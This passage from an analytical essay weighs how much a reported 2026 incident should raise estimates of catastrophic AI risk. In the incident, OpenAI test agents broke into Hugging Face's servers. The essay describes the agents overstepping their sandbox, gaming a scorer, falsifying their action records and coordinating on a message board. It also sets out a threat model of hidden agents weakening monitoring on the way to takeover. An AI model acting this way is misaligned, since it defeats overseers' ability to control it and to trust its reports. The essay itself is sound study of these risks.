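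On this theory, the pause letter raised a problem and had some public support, but its proposal wasn't ready. Nobody had worked out how governments would check that a lab had stopped training, or what should happen after six months. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, introduced their bill within two days of OpenAI's admission, so they had presumably drafted most of it beforehand. The bill may still fail, since Kingdon's policy windows often close without producing a new policy.

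### From the pause letter to Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the clearest successor to the pause letter, appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's admission. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building advanced AI. Most of the pause letter's signatories had come from outside the leading labs. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the new letter.

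The request was also more modest than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for an immediate halt. The lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described this as preparation in case a slowdown became necessary. The tools would include ways to verify a treaty, which the earlier proposal lacked.

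The AI workers' letter supporting a slowdown begins with the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress unpredictably. That is its stated reason, rather than the break-in. If the break-in had prompted the letter, the organisers would have had to collect more than 1,000 signatures across rival companies in a week, which would have been fast. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so at least one company was involved before publication.

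There is better evidence that the break-in affected Altman personally. According to a journalist quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and he began talking about a need to pace AI development. Astral Codex Ten's writer found this baffling, because Altman had read the arguments about AI risk for years and should have expected such an incident. But a focusing event could make an expert readier to act even though it may add little to what he believed.

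Astral Codex Ten also argued that the letter gave lab employees common knowledge that their bosses accepted talk of a slowdown. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of a fire alarm, and a letter can serve that purpose as well as an incident can. The essay *Warning shots* rejects the need for a deadly disaster and groups *Pacing the Frontier*, the extinction statement and the Hugging Face break-in as events that draw attention to the risk. It argues that people mostly haven't been paying attention, and that politicians who understood the danger to their own lives would act without seeing a catastrophe first. A reader replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and need something vivid. The 2023 polls give that reply some support, since 59% agreed with the extinction statement but daily worry hardly changed.

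### How attention comes back, and how it wears out

The Hugging Face story returned to the news several times because facts kept coming out. Forlini was writing about OpenAI's fuller account three weeks after the attack, and the reports of August 26 started another round of coverage. By September 1, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), much of the discussion was about what those reports left out. Commentators asked why OpenAI hadn't stopped the tests after finding the agents' message board, and why outside investigators had only six days on site. The continued coverage suggests that an incomplete disclosure can keep a story in the news longer than a complete one.

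Court cases renew attention at times the company doesn't control. California's suit against OpenAI could produce hearings, internal documents and testimony long after reporters would otherwise have stopped covering the story, or it could end in a quiet settlement. The pause letter led to no similar process because ignoring a petition isn't grounds for a lawsuit.

The effect of repeat incidents is harder to predict. The later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google put break-ins back in the news, but each new case was less surprising. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another EA Forum essay, compares this to the Cold War, when many nuclear near misses persuaded some people that deterrence was safe, because no city had been destroyed in a nuclear attack since 1945. The essay also predicts that early AI misbehaviour will look clumsy, even endearing, like a small child threatening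 to kill you. People who have laughed at several such cases may find it hard to take the next one seriously.

Repeated warnings can lose attention in the same way. The extinction statement came only two months after the pause letter, and CNN complained that journalists had begun to treat such letters as routine. Showing that repetition reduces attention would require comparing the coverage of successive similar incidents, allowing for how serious each one was. The summer of 2026 would be a good place to start, because several companies disclosed comparable break-ins within about two months.

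### Testing three cases against a checklist

A forum post from 2026 offers a more detailed way to predict whether a warning shot will succeed. Its authors believe that building superintelligence with present knowledge would kill everyone, and they advocate an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI. They list eight criteria. One, that the event is likely to happen, is irrelevant to events that have already happened. The other seven are:

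- timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent the disaster;
- visceral: it makes a strong impression;
- sudden: people experience it as a moment, not a gradual change;
- unexpected: it contradicts what the audience believed;
- attributed to AI: people accept that AI caused it, whether or not that is true;
- backlash: it turns people against further AI development;
- response available: advocates have a workable policy ready.

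The authors apply these criteria to hypothetical events such as an AI-assisted pandemic, and doubt that any warning shot will produce the response they want. The grades for the three cases below are not theirs, and other people could reasonably grade the cases differently.

| Criterion | Sydney (2023) | Pause letter (2023) | Hugging Face (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Pass | Pass | Uncertain: AI is far more capable |
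| Visceral | Pass for people who read the conversations | Fail | Uncertain: vivid, but few felt any effect |
| Sudden | Pass | Pass | Pass, though details emerged over weeks |
| Unexpected | Pass for most users | Uncertain: similar warnings since 2014 | Pass for the public, fail for many experts |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | No event to attribute | Pass, though many blame OpenAI |
| Backlash | Fail | Uncertain: support in polls, no pause | Uncertain: calls both for limits and for more AI in defence |
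| Response available | Only a product fix | Fail: no way to enforce a pause | Uncertain: a bill exists, treaty tools don't |

Sydney does surprisingly well on the checklist but changed little beyond Microsoft's product. It failed on backlash because many users complained that Microsoft had restricted the chatbot too much. A vivid story evidently isn't enough to bring about wider change. The pause letter had the opposite weakness, since it demanded limits on AI but gave people nothing to picture.

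The Hugging Face break-in clearly fails the checklist only among experts who had expected it, but several of its grades depend on what happens next. If a court or Congress imposes rules because of the break-in, it will seem that a response was available all along. The checklist would be more useful if someone graded events before knowing how they turned out.

The authors' definition of "success" also reflects their politics. They count only effective action against superintelligence, and they think spending on defences can weaken a backlash. By that standard, OpenAI's new monitoring is close to irrelevant. Someone who thinks companies can make powerful AI safe with better testing could apply the same seven criteria to pressure for better safeguards instead of backlash, and count the Hugging Face break-in as at least a partial success.

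## Is it reasonable to infer catastrophic risk from a small incident?

It can be, but a small incident supports only part of the argument, and people who draw opposite conclusions from the Hugging Face break-in mostly disagree about the rest. Written out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. The event revealed a tendency, meaning that the AI system would behave similarly in other situations.
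2. Later systems will have the same tendency.
3. Later systems will be able to do much more damage.
4. Safeguards will not improve fast enough to stop them.

The inference also depends on the unstated assumption that a system that would hack a company for a test score would do something far worse. Nobody has established this. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how the behaviour arose in training.

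The conclusion depends on all four premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If someone gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 24%. At 90% each, it is 66%. These percentages are invented, but they show how two people can agree fairly closely on every premise and still disagree widely about the conclusion.

### What one incident can support

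The break-in is mainly evidence of a tendency, because most of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. Judging whether the tendency will persist requires evidence from many models over time. Anthropic's newer models score zero on its old blackmail test, so companies can train some bad behaviour away. But Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that every model tested in a recent UK AI Security Institute study of hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said no lab has a robust solution.

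The attack is weaker evidence of growing AI abilities than it may seem. AB Statistical Consulting's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* concludes that it required no jump beyond the hacking skills already known from Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had followed those models closely would have learned little about what AI can do, but most people hadn't followed them. Security specialist Joshua Saxe still told Scientific American that he expected people to look back on the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety", because models are now capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems.

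The break-in shows that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate in July 2026. The days before the attack are better evidence for the claim that safeguards won't keep pace, because that claim is about a trend. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next evening. This is still evidence from one company in one summer, and OpenAI has since changed its monitoring.

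### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much an event should change someone's mind. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the event would be if the worrying hypothesis were true than if it were false.

Suppose that in a "high-risk" world AI will cause a catastrophe unless people take precautions, and in a "low-risk" world it won't. Someone starts by giving the high-risk world a 10% chance. They think that an event like the break-in had a probability of 0.6 in the high-risk world and 0.2 in the low-risk world. After the event, their chance of high risk should be:

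(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

Now suppose they decide that careless testing raised the probability of such an event to 0.5 even in the low-risk world. The same calculation gives 0.06 ÷ 0.51, or about 12%, so the event should hardly change their mind.

The formula doesn't include the amount of news coverage or how frightening the story is, so social amplification can make people more or less afraid than an event justifies. The result also depends heavily on a person's initial estimate of the risk. With the more alarming figures, two people who agree completely about the event but start at 1% and 50% should end at about 3% and 75%, respectively.

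Anyone who counts an incident as evidence of danger must also count its absence as evidence of safety. With the same figures, a period without a break-in should have lowered the 10% to about 5%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the related point that someone who now gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever reach 2%, and less than 10% likely that they will ever reach 10%. People who fully expect to become much more worried should be more worried already. But Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI predict growing worry, even among people who aren't very worried now.

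Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* recommends estimating in advance how often a type of disaster will happen, so that when one occurs, people can check their estimate instead of abandoning their whole worldview. Consistent with this approach, the same writer was baffled by Altman's reaction to the break-in. Bafflement is fair for someone who already thought such an event very likely, but most people had never made an estimate.

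### Several incidents with one cause

Three unrelated break-ins, each with a probability of 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low, would raise the chance of high risk from 10% to 25%, then to 50%, then to 75%. But if one faulty test set-up produced all three, the second break-in would raise the chance only from 25% to about 27%. Once the fault exists, more break-ins are likely whether the risk is high or low, with probabilities of perhaps 0.9 and 0.8 respectively.

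Besides being copies of just two models, many of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same reason to cheat. METR estimates that 30–40% of the target programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into using the specified flaw.

The break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models are more independent, because different companies trained those models. How much evidence they add depends on what they have in common. If careless test set-ups caused them all, the fourth company's case adds little to the third's. But if the cause is a training method that every leading company uses, people should worry about that method, and its failure at four companies is much stronger evidence of a problem with it than its failure at one.

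METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. They found that it often "uncritically" took the side of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that it had exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Most later essays about the agents' behaviour drew on METR's account, so the alarm in those essays is not independent evidence of risk.

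### The case for a large update

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, made the strongest case for inferring catastrophic risk from the attack. In a post quoted by Platformer, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared it with earlier reward hacks, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task. Six months earlier, a typical published example involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass. In July, more than 1,000 agents ran joint projects to fool the scorer, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

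She then argued that another jump of this kind in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to keep themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The hidden agents could recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring while the company handed over more of its work to them. Eventually they might control the company's AI development, at a time when governments and armies depended on its systems. Her six-month estimate applies only to the first step, not to a takeover.

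The case is strong because carelessness alone doesn't easily explain the details. A badly isolated test explains how the agents got out, but not why they carried on after working out how to produce every flag. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the agents were like students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. Platformer notes that METR found between three and six cases of an agent briefly considering whether to alert a human to cheating, hacking or other unwanted behaviour, but none did.

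Still, "50% of the way" is a feeling, not a measurement, and being halfway to something doesn't make it 50% likely, because the remaining steps could be much harder. The agents spent a few days trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, whereas a secret deployment would have to escape human attention for months. Cotra also infers a trend largely by comparing small cases with an enormous one, in which tens of thousands of agents ran at once without proper monitoring.

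### The case for a small update

Critics who blame the test are in effect arguing for a higher estimate of how likely the incident would be if catastrophic risk were low. Newport points out in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that systems are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers in ExploitGym. The test's creators had already found that models often got in through a flaw other than the one provided. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that some OpenAI staff were unsurprised by the attack. But the same report said that OpenAI had adopted "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic, which is a reason to suspect the models too. Newport was writing before METR's report, and assumed that the agents were only trying to get the answers.

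In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar makes the engineering argument in more detail. The agents could falsify records of their actions because they had access to them. Ordinary security practice is to keep such records where the monitored system can't alter them, and to watch for unusual network traffic. Haldar would examine the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, before blaming the model's goals.

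Others agree that the main failure was human. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, Tony Anscombe of the security firm ESET blames people for not setting proper boundaries. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, writes on the university's website that the agents were working within an inadequate scoring and detection system. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, blames competition between companies for making security an obstacle to their strongest incentive.

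The critics' case is stronger because there were so many agents. Suppose, to invent another figure, that only one agent in 1,000 would look for a way out, and that OpenAI ran 20,000. About 20 would then try, so the fact that some agent escaped would reveal little about a typical one. The number of agents doesn't explain why over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in. But those agents weren't a random sample, because impossible tasks had already led many of them to look for ways to cheat.

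### The facts in dispute

In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf said that basic engineering practices and accountability "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Cotra calls relying on secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Both could be right, since Khlaaf is talking about the July 2026 incident and Cotra is talking about future agents. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, told Live Science that models don't have intent, but he also wants developers to focus on aligning AI systems rather than controlling them, which is close to Cotra's conclusion.

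What separates the two sides is a handful of factual questions:

- **Do these models misbehave outside hacking tests?** The available evidence favours Cotra. OpenAI's agents started their first message board during ordinary training, and METR's 44 documented incidents involved agents that companies used internally.
- **Can developers train the tendency away?** The blackmail results are encouraging, but those tests were much simpler than a week of unsupervised work among hundreds of other agents.
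- **Will good isolation hold against more capable agents?** OpenAI's test was so poorly isolated that its failure says little about this.
- **Would the agents knowingly do serious harm?** Some refused to join the attack and a few tried to protect private data, but nobody has published a direct test.

Experiments could settle part of this. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The critics' case would be much stronger if the agents stopped cheating once they had solvable tasks and an honest way to give up, while Cotra's would be much stronger if they still conspired. But OpenAI has shut down the research model that did most of the damage, and METR couldn't question it.

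In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, Rao (2026) also asks for tests on which the two sides would predict different results. Without them, either side can treat almost anything as support. For example, the agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, but an admirer can call the mistake sophisticated because a well-designed scorer would have checked. Security specialists may be tempted to conclude that nothing new happened in this break-in if better isolation prevents another, but that wouldn't prove it. Rao takes a position between the two, that the agents clearly planned and to some extent organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own.

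### Does it matter that nobody was hurt?

In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen listed three possible reactions to the break-in. It happened sooner and more dramatically than he had expected, which is a reason to worry more. A Chinese model seemed to have done well in defence, and nobody was harmed, which are reasons to worry less. He thought the net effect was indeterminate.

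The point about defence rests on a mistake. As Astral Codex Ten replied, the Chinese model only analysed the attack afterwards and didn't stop anything. Astral Codex Ten answered Cowen's point about harm with two analogies. A mild cough doesn't make early cancer less serious, and light rain at the edge of a hurricane doesn't mean the storm will be weak.

The lack of harm is reassuring only to the extent that it was more likely if the risk is low than if it is high. Early failures will probably be small either way, because weaker systems come first, so the lack of harm should reassure people only slightly. It is still some evidence, since hundreds of agents had access to another company's servers and, as far as investigators know, used it to look for clues about a test. The analogies also depend on the disputed assumption that small problems with AI will grow into large ones. Doctors know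 from millions of patients that untreated cancer usually gets worse, but there is no such record for misbehaving AI.

### The missing denominator

A growing list of AI incidents may reflect growing use rather than growing danger. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a raw count depends on how often a system fails per use, how much people use it, and how likely anyone is to notice and report a failure.

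Suppose that reported incidents double from 10 to 20 in a year while use triples from one million tasks to three million. The reported rate has fallen from 10 per million to about 7. If people also reported half of all incidents in the second year, up from a quarter in the first, then the true number stayed at 40 and the true rate fell by two thirds. (These numbers are invented too.)

Outsiders can rarely do this calculation with real data, but they can for self-driving cars because California makes companies report both their collisions and the miles they drive. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press, held only 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and reports arrived an average of 170 days late. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had no record of use, so they estimated it from the popularity of deepfake software on a code-sharing site. They concluded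 that no one can calculate exact risks from current reporting, and suggested that expert panels instead judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or routine, much as health agencies do in an epidemic.

People want firmer answers than that. In early 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline described it as happening on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study".

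No AI company publishes the equivalent of miles driven for its agents, so METR's 44 incidents and the 80 or so that OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California could be a tiny fraction of agent runs or a worrying one. A falling rate wouldn't be entirely reassuring either, because the total number of incidents matters more than the rate when a single one could be catastrophic. In the invented example, if reporting had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen by a third while the true number of incidents doubled.

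### False alarm and false reassurance

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the proposed response. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution would certainly prevent it. A precaution that costs 1 unit is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and one that costs 20 units is worth taking if the chance is above 20%. In the worked example, the 1-unit precaution was worthwhile before the break-in and remains so whether the new estimate is 12% or 25%, but the 20-unit precaution is worthwhile only if the estimate is 25%.

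Companies can isolate their tests and put records out of the agents' reach without waiting for Cotra and her critics to settle their argument. How much the incident should change estimates of catastrophic risk matters much more when deciding on an international slowdown, which could delay useful medicines and other benefits for years. A false alarm might also lead people to ignore the next warning, and new rules could protect the largest companies from competition. According to Platformer, investors already complain that this protection is the real purpose of the talk about slowing down.

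False reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm, and nobody can correct a mistake that ends in extinction. This is a good reason to act on incomplete evidence. But if the assumed loss is large enough, it can seem to justify almost any precaution, including ones that don't work or that let a less careful developer take the lead. Justifying a precaution therefore also requires evidence about how likely the danger is and whether the precaution would help.

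### Waiting for a disaster

Some people would rather wait for an incident that does serious harm before accepting expensive measures. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reply that people would learn little even from a disaster unless they already had an explanation of what it would mean. If an AI system controlling hospital equipment killed several thousand intensive-care patients, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers offered whatever explanation protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have accepted a different explanation or lost interest. Similarly, people who have heard only about hacking might respond to a break-in by AI agents with better rules on hacking, and never consider loss of control over AI.

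Rao warns that people with a ready-made explanation may fit every event into it. Writing down predictions beforehand would help, especially if they include events that would count against the explanation.

Waiting for a clear warning is also risky because it may never come. Agents that get better at falsifying their records could leave investigators with little evidence, and the first unmistakable failure could be the catastrophe itself. Governments have acted on a theoretical danger before. The United States took the destructive power of nuclear weapons seriously years before anyone had detonated one, although it responded by building them.

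People who favor learning from experience compare AI to aviation, where investigators of real crashes discover faults that nobody had predicted in a laboratory. The comparison supports studying small incidents thoroughly, but it is a weak argument for waiting for a large one, because aviation could continue after each crash that investigators learned from.
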